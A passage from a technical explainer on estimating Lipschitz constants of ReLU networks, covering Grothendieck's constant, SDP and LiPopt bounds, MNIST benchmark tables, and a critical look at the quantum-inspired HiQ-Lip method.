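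Jean-Louis Krivine found a much better method in the 1970s, which changes the vectors before rounding them. The aim is to make every term shrink by exactly the same factor, so that cancellation does no harm. If the new vectors have inner product sin(γx) wherever the old ones had x, the expected product of their labels is

(2/π) arcsin(sin(γx)) = (2γ/π)x.

It remains to find the largest possible γ. The expansion of sin(γx) is γx − γ³x³/6 + γ⁵x⁵/120 − …, and each power of x is an inner product of unit vectors. Concatenating these vectors, scaled by the square roots of γ, γ³/6, γ⁵/120 and so on, gives the new vector for an input. The new vector for a hidden unit is built the same way, except that the pieces for the negative terms change sign. Each new vector has squared length γ + γ³/6 + γ⁵/120 + … = sinh γ. This must equal 1, so γ = ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.881, and the common factor 2γ/π is about 0.561.

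The new vectors have infinitely many coordinates, but the algorithm uses only their inner products. Alon and Naor solve a further SDP to find finite-dimensional vectors with the same inner products. The resulting algorithm achieves an expected value above 56% of the maximum, and the same guarantee holds for the cut norm.

A rounding method with a better guarantee can still do worse on some networks. For the triangle, Krivine's rounding gives 1.46 on average, whereas plain hyperplane rounding always gives 2. Some of the loss comes from rounding the input vectors as well as the activation vectors. Keeping only the activation pattern and choosing the best input signs for it raises Krivine's average to 1.95. Since every pattern gives a valid lower bound, it makes sense to try both methods and keep the best pattern. The ratio of the SDP value to that lower bound then limits the error for that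 network, and may be far below 1.78.

### The value of K_G

Grothendieck showed that K_G lies between π/2 ≈ 1.571 and about 2.301, according to the table of historical bounds in *The real Grothendieck constant*. Krivine lowered the upper bound to π/(2 ln(1 + √2)), about 1.7822, and conjectured that this was the exact value. A. M. Davie in 1984 and James Reeds in 1991 independently raised the lower bound to 1.6769. In 2011, Braverman and three co-authors disproved Krivine's conjecture by showing that K_G is smaller than his bound, but the improvement was so small that they did not state it.

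The bounds improved several times in 2026. In March, *The Grothendieck Constant is Strictly Larger than Davie-Reeds' Bound* (2026) raised the lower bound by about 10⁻¹², the first improvement since Davie and Reeds. In June, *An Upper Bound on Grothendieck's Constant* (2026) lowered the upper bound by an explicit 10⁻⁵. The first large improvement came in August, when *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised the lower bound to 6π/11, or about 1.7135. Saha and colleagues proved a limit on how well any rounding rule of Krivine's general type can perform, and used an older theorem that such rules come arbitrarily close to the best possible. Earlier proofs had instead exhibited matrices with a large ratio.

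In October, Heilman and colleagues proved that 1.773 ≤ K_G ≤ 1.7799, and their numerical results suggest a value of about 1.779. Their upper bound comes from choosing at random among 32 rounding rules, which they found and checked with the help of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Their search for hard matrices required computing ∞→1 norms repeatedly. Computing these norms is NP-hard, so they used heuristics in the search and proved the final bounds separately. Peng lowered the upper bound very slightly later that month.

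These results improve the guarantee for Lipschitz constants but don't change the SDP, so its bound for a given network stays the same. The guaranteed factor has fallen from 1.7822 to 1.7799, an improvement of 0.13%. The lower bound on K_G matters more, because it means that the SDP's worst-case factor is at least 1.773 and further work on K_G can hardly improve the guarantee.

### Can any fast method guarantee more?

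Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer showed in 2009 that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, it is NP-hard to approximate the ∞→1 norm within any factor smaller than K_G. If P ≠ NP as well, no fast algorithm can guarantee a better factor than this SDP. Their proof builds hard problems from a matrix on which the SDP does badly, meaning one with a large ratio between the vector maximum and the sign maximum. The result also applies to the formal constant, because the network of absolute values built from M has a formal constant of exactly ‖M‖∞→1.

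Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. A unique game consists of variables, each of which takes one of k labels, and constraints on pairs of variables. In every constraint, each label of one variable permits exactly one label of the other. For example, a constraint might require one variable's label to be three more than the other's, modulo k. Max-cut on an unweighted graph is the two-label case in which every constraint requires the labels to differ.

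A labelling that satisfies all the constraints is easy to find if one exists. One picks a label for one variable, follows the constraints to label its neighbours, then their neighbours, and tries another starting label if a contradiction appears. The conjecture concerns games in which a few constraints may have to fail. Under the conjecture, for any small ε and δ there is a number of labels k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints can hold at once from games where at most a fraction δ can.

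OpenAI published a proof of the unique games conjecture on October 6, 2026, in the same release as its theorem on max-cut. The catalogue *OpenAI Math* (2026) describes the proof as a polynomial-time reduction from the logic problem 3SAT to unique games, for all fixed ε and δ between 0 and ½. The release includes a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The conjecture is now a theorem, so Raghavendra and Steurer's result depends only on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

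A day after the proof was released, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had understood it yet. He quoted the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years and found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help. The higher threshold, K_G, depends on this proof, but the threshold of 1.138 for the formal constant does not, because OpenAI's theorem on max-cut has a separate proof.

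For a network whose formal constant is 425, the new threshold means that no method that is fast on every network can guarantee an answer between 425 and 753. The SDP guarantees one between 425 and 757. The SDP's guarantee and the hardness threshold both equal K_G, so 753 and 757 differ only because the exact value of K_G is unknown.

The best guaranteed factor depends on the norm used to measure perturbations. For Euclidean perturbations, Wang and colleagues give a similar SDP that overestimates the formal constant by a factor of at most √(π/2), or about 1.25, and guaranteeing a smaller factor is NP-hard. The Euclidean problem is easier to approximate because the matrix in its objective is positive semidefinite, which restricts how the terms can cancel. For ℓp perturbations with p strictly between 1 and 2, no constant factor can be guaranteed under standard assumptions.

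None of this prevents a stronger relaxation from giving a better bound on a particular network. One way to strengthen the SDP is to add inequalities that all signs satisfy but some unit vectors violate. If a, b and c are each +1 or −1, then

ab − ac ≤ 1 − bc and ab + bc + ca ≥ −1.

The bound for the triangle becomes exact if the inner products must satisfy the corresponding inequalities. By the inequality on the left, each input contributes at most 1 minus the inner product of its two hidden-unit vectors, so the three inputs together contribute at most 3 minus the sum of the three inner products. By the inequality on the right, that sum is at least −1, so the total is at most 4 and the bound, which is half the total, is at most 2. The vectors at 120° violate the inequality on the right because their inner products add up to −1.5.

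There are four such inequalities for every three nodes, or about 750 million for a digit classifier with 1,041 nodes. A solver would have to start without them and add only those that its current solution violates. The result is still a valid upper bound and is never higher than the basic SDP value. The hardness theorem implies that, unless P = NP, the bound for some networks is too high by a factor close to K_G even with all the inequalities added.

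## How tight and how fast are the classical methods on trained networks?

On digit classifiers small enough for an exact calculation, the SDP overestimates the formal constant by 5% to 9%, although it is only guaranteed to stay within 78%. On networks with 256 hidden units, the SDP takes one to two minutes. Its bound there is less than half that of LiPopt, a method based on linear programming, and less than a sixth of the product of the layer norms. Nobody has computed the exact value at that size, but a lower bound shows that the SDP's bound is at most 38% too high.

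### The product of the layer norms

The norm product is the largest row norm of W times the sum of the absolute output weights. It is always an upper bound, and computing it takes a single pass over the weights.

Two networks that compute the same function can have very different products. Because ReLU(λz) = λReLU(z) for any positive λ, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the network's output unchanged, but it can make the product much larger. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* that, for the Euclidean norm, every ReLU network has equivalent networks with arbitrarily large products.

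Rescaling can also lower the product. For ℓ∞ perturbations and one hidden layer, the best rescaling gives every row of W an ℓ1 norm of 1, which turns the product into the 1-path-norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of A. In the network with two inputs and three hidden units, this lowers the bound from 9 to 8. Kuang and colleagues tried rescaling on a three-layer digit classifier with Euclidean norms. It lowered the product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds, more than half the reduction achieved by a method based on semidefinite programming, which reached 17.88 in almost five minutes.

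Rescaling does not account for cancellation between units. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adds that the product bound is valid for any activation function whose slope stays between −1 and 1, so it does not use the fact that a ReLU's slope is never negative.

### Brute force and sampling

Brute force tries all 2^h patterns and returns the exact formal constant. Sampling uses only the patterns that the sampled inputs produce, so it gives a lower bound on both constants.

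### LiPopt and its certificates

*Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) proposed LiPopt, which gives upper bounds. LiPopt starts from the expression sᵀAy and writes each sign as s = 2z − 1, so that all the variables z and y lie between 0 and 1. This gives a polynomial p, and a number λ is an upper bound on the formal constant if λ − p is never negative. One way to prove this is to write λ − p as a sum of products of the factors z, 1 − z, y and 1 − y, with no negative coefficients.

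Take ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the absolute value of x, whose formal constant is 1. Here p = (2z − 1)(y₁ − y₂), and multiplying out confirms that

1 − p = z(1 − y₁) + zy₂ + (1 − z)y₁ + (1 − z)(1 − y₂).

No term on the right can be negative, so p is at most 1. The 1-path-norm of this network is 2, so the certificate accounts for the cancellation between the two units.

A linear program can find such certificates. One fixes the degree, which is the largest number of factors allowed in a product, and lists all products up to that degree. The program then finds the coefficients that give the smallest λ for which both sides are equal as polynomials. Krivine proved in 1964 that every λ above the maximum of p has a certificate of some degree, so the bound approaches the formal constant as the degree rises. For a network with one hidden layer, the degree must be at least 2 because p contains products of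 two variables.

The triangle network shows what a higher degree can add. Its formal constant is 2 and its SDP bound is 2.60. At degree 2 the linear program gives 3, the sum of three certificates like the one above, one for each input. At degree 3 it can also use the expression

y₁y₂y₃ + (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂)(1 − y₃),

which is 1 if all three units are in the same state and 0 otherwise. This is enough to prove that at most two of the three pairs of units can differ, and the bound falls to 2.

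At degree 2, LiPopt's bound is never less than half the 1-path-norm, which takes only one pass over the weights to compute. This is because a degree-2 certificate examines only two variables at a time, so it cannot rule out a case where every variable is a fair coin toss and all the pairs are perfectly correlated. In this case, each input's coin always agrees with a hidden unit's coin if the weight between them is positive, and always disagrees if it is negative. Any single pair of coins could behave like this, though usually not all pairs at once. The average of aᵢⱼsᵢyⱼ would be half of |aᵢⱼ|, and the bound has to be at least the sum of these averages, which is half the 1-path-norm.

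The computation quickly becomes too large as the degree rises. For 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, Latorre and colleagues count about 1.5 million products at degree 2 and 930 million at degree 3. LiPopt reduces this number by using only products of variables in the same group, where each group is one hidden unit and the inputs that feed it. This helps most when the network has few connections. On randomly weighted networks, many of them sparse, LiPopt at degree 3 gave tighter bounds than the SDP in every configuration tested.

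In a fully connected network every group contains all the inputs, so the saving is much smaller. Wang and colleagues estimated from LiPopt's progress that it would take at least 200 hours at degree 3 for a digit classifier with only eight hidden units. *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022) reports that LiPopt ran out of memory with 500 hidden units.

Grouping can also loosen the bound. Latorre and colleagues warn that the bound may no longer approach the formal constant if some connections are missing. This happens for the triangle. No group contains all three hidden units, so the expression that lowered the bound to 2 is unavailable, and the bound remains 3 at every degree.

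### Two comparisons on MNIST

Wang and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 256 units on MNIST for ten epochs, all with test accuracy above 92%. They bounded the Lipschitz constant of the score for the digit 8, using LiPopt at degree 2 and sampling at 200,000 inputs. He and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 on newly trained networks of the same sizes. Both comparisons use GeoLIP as the SDP.

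| Hidden units | Sampling (lower bound) | Brute force (exact) | SDP (upper bound) | LiPopt (upper bound) | Norm product (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (2022) | 134.76 | 134.76 | 142.19 | 180.38 | 411.90 |
| 16 (2022) | 175.24 | 175.24 | 185.18 | 259.44 | 578.54 |
| 64 (2022) | 253.89 | – | 287.60 | 510.00 | 1,207.70 |
| 128 (2022) | 266.22 | – | 346.27 | 780.46 | 2,004.34 |
| 256 (2022) | 306.98 | – | 425.04 | 1,011.65 | 2,697.38 |
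| 8 (2026) | 112.04 | 112.04 | 121.86 | 158.49 | 353.29 |
| 16 (2026) | 176.74 | 176.76 | 186.05 | 260.48 | 616.64 |
| 64 (2026) | 232.89 | – | 275.67 | 448.62 | 1,289.44 |
| 128 (2026) | 272.94 | – | 338.20 | 751.76 | 1,977.49 |
| 256 (2026) | 333.99 | – | 449.60 | 1,088.12 | 2,914.16 |

The running times are in seconds. Those from 2022 are averages over the ten digits.

| Hidden units | SDP, 2022 | SDP, 2026 | LiPopt, 2022 | LiPopt, 2026 | Brute force, 2022 | Brute force, 2026 |
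|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21.5 | 24.07 | 1,533 | 1,544 | under 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 22.3 | 26.84 | 1,572 | 1,592 | 4.8 | 52.68 |
| 64 | 31.7 | 42.33 | 1,831 | 1,855 | – | – |
| 128 | 42.2 | 58.79 | 2,055 | 2,076 | – | – |
| 256 | 70.9 | 99.24 | 2,690 | 2,731 | – | – |

The 2022 times are for the primal form of the SDP. The dual form gave the same values but took 976 seconds at 256 units. LiPopt takes over 25 minutes even with eight units, where brute force takes a tenth of a second. LiPopt and GeoLIP use different solvers and programming languages, which may explain part of the difference between their times.

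LiPopt's bound also gets looser relative to the SDP's as the network gets wider, going from about 1.3 times the SDP's at 8 units to 2.4 times at 256 in both sets of networks. This fits the coin-toss argument. A wider network has more units whose slopes can cancel, so the 1-path-norm tends to grow faster than the formal constant, and LiPopt's bound is always at least half the 1-path-norm. The 1-path-norm of the 256-unit network from 2022 is therefore at most twice LiPopt's bound of 1,011.65, or about 2,023. This means that rescaling the units would have lowered the network's norm product by about a quarter or more.

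The 2022 results also show that converting a Euclidean bound is a fast and competitive way to bound the ℓ∞ constant, although Wang and colleagues dismiss this approach. Their Euclidean SDP takes about four seconds to give 18.59 for 256 units, apparently for the same network. Multiplying by √784 = 28 gives an ℓ∞ bound of about 521, which is 22% above the direct SDP bound and about half of LiPopt's. From 16 units upwards, the converted bound is always tighter than LiPopt's, and it is never more than 34% above the direct bound. The conversion loses little when the gradient's entries are similar in magnitude for most pixels, which seems to be the case here.

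### Why the SDP does so much better than its guarantee

Brute force gives the exact formal constant for four networks. The SDP bound is 5.5% and 5.7% too high for the networks from 2022 with 8 and 16 units, and 8.8% and 5.3% too high for those from 2026. For these networks, the bound is nearly as close to the true constant as to the formal one, because sampling found inputs whose gradient norm equals the formal constant or falls short of it by 0.02.

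At 256 units, the SDP bound is 38% above the sampled value in 2022 and 35% above it in 2026. It is unclear how much of this gap is the SDP's error. The 200,000 samples cover only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁷⁷ activation patterns, so sampling probably misses the largest norm by more than it does at 16 units. The SDP may also do worse on wider networks. Rounding the SDP solution to an activation pattern and improving that pattern by local search would give a better lower bound on the largest norm.

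The guarantee has to cover every matrix, including those built to give the SDP the greatest possible advantage over signs, and there is no reason to expect a trained network to resemble those. The extra node also limits how much the SDP can gain. The SDP exceeds the formal constant by spreading the vectors of the hidden units apart, so that their slopes cancel less. But each unit contributes to the gradient in proportion to half the length of the sum of its vector and the extra node's. It contributes fully when the two vectors are equal and only 71% as much when they are at 90°, so spreading the vectors also reduces the units' contributions. This reduction doesn't occur in the triangle, because the extra node plays no part there.

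A calculation for random weights suggests how large this effect can be. Suppose the entries of A are independent normal draws, with many hidden units and far more inputs than hidden units. The largest gradient then has nearly all hidden units on. The best vectors for the SDP lie only about 32° from the extra node's vector, and the bound is about 2% too high. Without the extra node, the vectors can be perpendicular to one another without lowering the objective, and the SDP overestimates the ∞→1 norm by about 25%. Trained weights are not random, so the calculation makes a small error plausible but doesn't predict its size.

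### Bounds for the neighbourhood of one image

Computing a local bound starts with finding the hidden units that cannot switch on or off near the given image. If no input coordinate changes by more than ε, the sum a hidden unit receives changes by at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of its row of W. A unit therefore cannot switch if its sum at the image is further than this from zero.

In the example with two inputs and three hidden units, the sums entering the units are 1, −2 and 1 at the input (0, 1). With ε = 0.2 these sums change by at most 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, so no unit can switch. The gradient is (1, 2) throughout the region and the local constant is exactly 3, compared with 4 globally. With ε = 0.8 this calculation no longer determines whether any unit is on or off. The first entry of the gradient can be anywhere from −1 to 3 and the second from −2 to 2. Adding the largest absolute values gives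 a bound of 5, which is larger than the global constant because no single activation pattern produces both extremes.

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) reduces this error by bounding each quantity with linear functions of earlier ones instead of fixed numbers. These bounds keep some information about which units affect several entries at once. Splitting the problem into cases makes them tighter. If the second unit in the example is on, the first entry of the gradient cannot be negative and the second entry cannot be positive, so the ℓ1 norm is the linear expression 3 + y₁ − 2y₃, which is at most 4. If the second unit is off, the linear bounds give about 3.7. The larger of the two bounds, 4, is the exact maximum over all patterns.

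Kuang and colleagues note that bound propagation becomes uninformative for large regions, but that for small enough regions the local constant can be computed to any accuracy in polynomial time. Later work has made progress on both small regions, with ECLipsE-Gen-Local, and the whole input space, with ExLipBaB. Kuang and colleagues also cite a 2026 method by Biertümpfel and others that combines an SDP with an exponential-time search.

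LiPopt can use the same information about the units by replacing each slope's range of 0 to 1 with a narrower one. On random networks, Latorre and colleagues found local bounds clearly below the global ones. But LiPopt still treats the undecided units as independent, so its bound may allow for combinations of slopes that no input in the region produces.

Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, include the input and the biases and so aim at the true constant. If a unit receives the sum r and has slope v, they require

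v(v − 1) = 0 and (v − ½)r ≥ 0.

The first condition makes v equal to 0 or 1, and the second makes it match the sign of r. Together with limits on the input, these conditions describe the true constant over the region exactly. A hierarchy of increasingly large SDPs gives upper bounds on it. For an input of 784 pixels, the second level would need matrices with more than 300,000 rows, so Chen and colleagues apply it only to small groups of variables and use the first level to connect them.

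They compared this with LiPopt on random networks with 80 inputs and 80 hidden units. For a fully connected network, their global bound was 2.68 after 10 seconds, and LiPopt's at degree 3 was 4.68 after 71 seconds. Sampling gave a lower bound of 1.86. For a sparser network, the two upper bounds were much closer, at 1.45 and 1.55. The exact description of the slopes probably contributed little to the advantage on the fully connected network. With 80 generic rows of 80 weights, every pattern of slopes occurs for some input, so the true and formal constants are equal. The gain must come from using semidefinite instead of linear programs. The exact description should matter more for local bounds, where the region rules out many patterns.

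### Do the bounds certify anything useful?

The earlier example was an image with a gap of 20 between the two highest scores. If the bounds for the 256-unit network from 2022 are treated as bounds on the gap's Lipschitz constant, the SDP certifies that image against changes of up to about twelve grey levels per pixel, LiPopt about five, and the norm product fewer than two.

Training can make the bound smaller. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang added the dual form of the SDP to the training objective and adjusted the dual variables along with the weights. Each training step then involves calculating an eigenvalue to keep the bound valid, but not solving an SDP. Their network is guaranteed to misclassify at most 35% of digits under attacks of size 0.1. This guarantee is weak, since the network misclassifies only 4.2% of unaltered digits.

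Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, use an SDP bound for the Euclidean norm to improve networks after ordinary training. They fix the output weights, the SDP's multipliers and the on/off state of each hidden unit on each training example. Choosing the hidden weights is then a convex problem that a standard solver can solve to its global optimum. The original weights remain among the candidates, so the result cannot be worse on the combined measure of prediction error and Lipschitz bound. On some regression datasets, the new networks were both more accurate and more robust to attack. The dual SDP for ℓ∞ perturbations has a similar form, so the idea may carry over, but they do not test this.

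Networks can also be trained with the norm product, which needs no SDP. This has worked better for Euclidean perturbations than for ℓ∞ ones, probably because the norm product is looser in the ℓ∞ case. Wang and colleagues found that, at 256 units, it is 2.4 times the sampled value in the Euclidean case and 8.8 times in the ℓ∞ case. Keeping such a loose bound small restricts the network far more than robustness requires.

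Kuang and colleagues argue that the product need not be loose if the network is designed and trained for it. They replace ReLU with pairs of sines and cosines, which never have zero slope at the same time, and constrain the product during training. In classification, this gave a lower loss than existing methods, including some based on SDPs, for most of the Euclidean bounds they tested.

*Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞* (Kuang and Lin, April 2026) extended the approach to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. It uses activation functions that always pass on some change at full strength, such as the absolute value, whose slope is always 1 or −1. The norm of each layer is then the largest row or column sum, which takes about as long to compute as running the network once.

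Such an activation function does not by itself make the norm product tight. The network |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| has an ℓ∞ constant of 2, but its norm product is 2 × 2 = 4. Training has to remove the remaining cancellation. The max-cut problem becomes slightly simpler, because a unit with slope 1 or −1 is never off, so the formal constant is exactly the ∞→1 norm of A, with no extra node. Kuang and Lin tested their networks on a flow in the plane and a model of opinions among four people, so the method's value for certifying image classifiers is still unknown.

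Another way to build in an ℓ∞ bound is to change what each unit computes. A unit can output the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a stored vector. This distance never changes by more than the largest change in any input coordinate, so any stack of layers made from such units has an ℓ∞ constant of at most 1, which we know without multiplying layer norms. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* gives a theoretical reason to prefer this design. It proves that networks with norm-bounded weight matrices and standard activation functions cannot represent some simple functions that are robust to ℓ∞ perturbations, whereas units based on maxima or sorted inputs can.

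## Can QUBO solvers and quantum hardware do better?

QUBO solvers search for a single good activation pattern, so they can raise the lower bound on the formal constant but cannot supply the upper bound that a certificate needs. HiQ-Lip, which He and colleagues designed for quantum hardware, produced values close to those of the SDP in less than half the time at 256 hidden units. However, those values seem to come from a simulation on an ordinary computer, and they are not reliable upper or lower bounds.

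### Alternating maximisation

The simplest search alternates between finding the best pattern y for the current signs s and the best s for the current y. We start with any sign vector s and switch on exactly the hidden units whose entries in Aᵀs are positive. We then replace s with the signs of the new gradient Ay, and repeat until nothing changes. No step lowers sᵀAy, so the search ends after finitely many improvements.

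In the example with two inputs and three hidden units, starting from s = (1, 1) gives Aᵀs = (3, −1, 0), so only unit 1 turns on. The gradient is (2, 1), which has the same signs as s, so the search stops at a value of 3. Starting from (−1, −1) turns on unit 2, whose gradient (1, −2) has signs (1, −1). These signs turn on units 1 and 2, which gives the formal constant, 4. Of the four possible starts, two end at 4, one at 3 and one at 2.

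Each round takes two multiplications by A, or about 400,000 scalar multiplications for a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 256 hidden units. An ordinary computer can therefore try many random starts in a minute. Karapetyan and Punnen (2012), in *Heuristic algorithms for the bipartite unconstrained 0-1 quadratic programming problem*, noticed that only a few variables change after the first couple of rounds, so they save time by updating the sums instead of recomputing them.

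They also propose a stronger search that takes about as long per pass. It reverses one sign at a time and chooses the best pattern for the new signs before deciding whether to keep the change. In the example, this reaches 4 from every start. They compare their methods with a leading heuristic for general QUBO problems and conclude that the bipartite problem needs its own algorithms. A general solver must handle a larger problem and cannot use the fact that one side determines the other.

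Alternating maximisation has no useful worst-case guarantee. Punnen, Sripratak and Karapetyan (2013), in *Average value of solutions for the bipartite boolean quadratic programs*, report that it does reasonably well on average but prove that it can stop at a value below the average of all solutions. That failure cannot occur here, because reversing s reverses the sign of sᵀAy, so the average is 0, and the search never ends below 0. It can still end far from the maximum. For the network ReLU(x) + 1000ReLU(−x), starting from s = 1 turns on only the first unit and stops at 1, although the constant is 1,000. Starting from s = −1 finds 1,000 immediately, which is why restarts matter.

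### Annealing and Ising machines

Simulated annealing changes one variable at a time and accepts a change that lowers the value by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T starts high and gradually falls. In the example, the search can escape from the value of 3 by switching on unit 2, which lowers the value to 2, and then reversing the second sign, which raises it to 4. It accepts the first step with probability 37% at T = 1, but only 0.7% at T = 0.2. Fujitsu's Digital Annealer is a conventional chip for this kind of search. According to Shaglel and colleagues, it evaluates every possible single change at once and holds up to 8,192 variables with any connections between them. The digit classifier's whole graph has about a thousand nodes, so it would fit.

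A quantum annealer represents each variable by a superconducting qubit. A field initially keeps every qubit in a superposition of +1 and −1. The machine then weakens the field while strengthening the couplings that encode the problem. If it does this slowly enough and with little noise, the qubits end in a low-energy arrangement, ideally the lowest. To escape a local minimum, simulated annealing has to climb over an energy barrier, so its chance of escape depends on the barrier's height. Qubits can also tunnel through the barrier, and *When Does Quantum Annealing Outperform Classical Methods?* (Ohal and Boulanger, 2026) explains that the chance of this depends mainly on the barrier's width. Quantum annealers should therefore do best when barriers are tall and thin.

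A coherent Ising machine uses pulses of light that circulate in a loop of optical fibre. Each pulse settles into one of two phases, which stand for +1 and −1. *A versatile coherent Ising computing platform* (Wei, Ai and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine from the Beijing company QBoson with 211 pulses, of which 100 represent variables and the rest help to stabilise the loop. On every trip round the loop, a detector measures the pulses, an electronic chip calculates how the others should influence each one, and a modulator feeds this back as extra light. Ordinary electronics therefore calculate all the couplings, and Wei and colleagues call the device a hybrid. As the laser power rises past a threshold, the pulses tend to settle into the arrangement that loses the least light, which corresponds to the lowest energy.

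For Lipschitz problems, the number of couplings between variables is as important as the number of variables. D-Wave's Advantage2, the annealer that Ohal and Boulanger used, has about 4,400 qubits with up to 20 couplings each, or at most about 44,000 in total. The digit classifier needs 200,704, one between each input and each hidden unit, so its graph cannot fit on the chip. The coherent Ising machine can couple any two of its variables, but it handles only 100 variables.

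### How HiQ-Lip works

HiQ-Lip shrinks the graph until it fits on a small machine, solves the small problem, and then works back to the full graph. It uses the bipartite graph of inputs and hidden units without the extra node, and the goal is to minimise the energy

H = −Σ aᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ,

where all the variables are +1 or −1. The method has five steps.

1. Place every node on a sphere so as to minimise the sum of aᵢⱼ times the squared distance between nodes i and j. This pulls together nodes with a large positive weight between them and pushes apart those with a negative weight.
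2. Merge the closest pairs and add up the weights of their edges. Repeat both steps until the graph is small enough for the machine, which He and colleagues take to mean about 100 nodes.
3. Solve the max-cut problem on the smallest graph with a coherent Ising machine, another quantum device or a simulation.
4. Undo the last round of merging and give both nodes of each pair the label of the merged node.
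5. Calculate a "gain" for every node, re-optimise the nodes with the highest gains while keeping the others fixed, and accept the result if it lowers H. Stop after about three attempts without a significant improvement, then return to step 4 until the original graph is restored.

If every merging round halves the number of nodes, the 1,040 nodes of the digit classifier become 520, 260, 130 and finally 65. Each round computes A_c = PᵀA_fP, where A_f holds the weights of the finer graph and A_c those of the coarser one. P has a row for each old node and a column for each new one, with a 1 where the old node belongs to the new one.

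In the small example, we can merge input 1 with unit 1 (weight 2) and input 2 with unit 3 (weight 1), leaving unit 2 on its own. The edges inside the merged nodes always contribute 2 + 1 = 3. The weight between the first merged node and unit 2 is 1, the weight between the second and unit 2 is −2, and the weights between the two merged nodes sum to −1 + 1 = 0. The best labelling gives 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, which is also the maximum of the original problem without the extra node.

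Merging forces nodes to share a label, so it can lower the maximum but never raise it. If we instead merged input 1 and unit 3, which are joined by a weight of −1, the best value would be 4. The re-optimisation in step 5 is meant to repair such mistakes.

The gain formula in He and colleagues' paper has the wrong sign for their energy H. It adds the weights of a node's edges to neighbours with the same label and subtracts the weights of its other edges, which gives the increase in the cut's weight if the node changes sides. But minimising H means minimising the cut's weight, so the nodes with the highest gains are the worst ones to switch. If the program follows the formula, it wastes effort by re-optimising the wrong nodes first, though the check on H would still stop it from accepting a worse solution.

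### Results with one hidden layer

He and colleagues tested HiQ-Lip on the same five MNIST networks as the classical methods.

| Hidden units | HiQ-Lip's value | Relative to the SDP bound | Relative to the exact formal constant | HiQ-Lip's time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 127.96 | +5.0% | +14.2% | 24.55 |
| 16 | 186.09 | +0.02% | +5.3% | 26.46 |
| 64 | 278.40 | +1.0% | – | 29.66 |
| 128 | 329.33 | −2.6% | – | 34.75 |
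| 256 | 448.89 | −0.2% | – | 44.79 |

At 256 units, the SDP took 99.24 seconds, or 2.2 times as long. He and colleagues say their estimates differ from the SDP's by less than 3% at every size, but the difference at eight units is 5%.

These results appear to come from simulation. He and colleagues write that they solved the QUBO problems with a "simulated quantum SDK" and ran additional tests on a QBoson machine. An earlier version of their paper states that QBoson's software simulated the quantum part, and it reports the same values, with running times that match to a hundredth of a second. The two versions name different computers, an Intel Core i7 and a Xeon, so it is unclear which one produced the times.

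The factor of 2.2 compares two programs on conventional hardware, one of which, the SDP solver, computes an upper bound, while the other, HiQ-Lip, searches for a good solution. Alternating maximisation with many restarts would be a more natural comparison for HiQ-Lip, but He and colleagues did not test it.

### Is the result an upper bound?

The equations in He and colleagues' HiQ-Lip paper imply that a search of this kind gives a lower bound on the quantity it maximises, although the paper calls HiQ-Lip's values tight upper bounds.

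The earlier version contained an appendix arguing for the upper bound. It reasoned that merging, hardware noise and incomplete refinement can only leave the energy too high, so that H found ≥ min H. This is correct, but H is minus the quantity of interest. Reversing the signs gives

−H found ≤ −min H = ‖A‖∞→1.

In the small example, min H is −6. A search that stops at −4 satisfies −4 ≥ −6 but reports 4, which is below the maximum of 6. The version published at AAAI in 2026 omits the appendix and describes the method as a heuristic that aims at approximate solutions. However, it still refers to upper bounds throughout and explains values above the brute-force result as "expected for an upper-bound method".

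Those values need another explanation. The exact formal constant is 112.04 at 8 units and 176.76 at 16, and no pattern can exceed it, so 127.96 and 186.09 cannot be values of the exact objective. The same is true of HiQ-Lip's 278.40 at 64 units. Brute force is impractical at that size, but 278.40 is above the SDP bound of 275.67, which no pattern can exceed.

The missing extra node is one possible cause, since without it the maximum can be up to twice the formal constant. Excesses of 14% and 5% are well within that range. Something else could also be the cause, such as an error in rescaling the weights for the solver. He and colleagues do not give the formula that turns the final solution into an estimate, so the cause is unclear from their paper.

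If the missing node is the cause, only half of the reported value is certain to be a lower bound. At 256 units, that half is 224, less than the 334 that sampling found. If some activation pattern gave the full 448.89, the SDP bound of 449.60 would be within 0.2% of the formal constant. HiQ-Lip's result is not evidence that such a pattern exists, because no pattern can produce the values it reports at smaller sizes.

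An easy way to get a valid lower bound from the final labels t is to switch on the units with label +1, compute the ℓ1 norm of Ay, do the same for the units with label −1, and keep the larger result. In the example, the labels (1, 1, −1) give 4 and 2, so the bound is 4. Adding the extra node would also correct the objective, but it would add one variable. The machine that Wei and colleagues describe has no separate way to represent a field acting on single variables, so it would need this node anyway.

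### The hardware test

He and colleagues also ran subproblems from a network with 64 hidden units on a coherent Ising machine, with a limit of 500 variables. The machine took 0.09 milliseconds on average, and simulated annealing took 0.5 seconds, more than 5,000 times as long. The machine's solutions were 8% to 116% better. In a separate check, it returned the same solution five times in a row for the same problem. One of the paper's six authors, Kai Wen, works for QBoson, which makes the machine, and also co-wrote the paper by Wei and colleagues.

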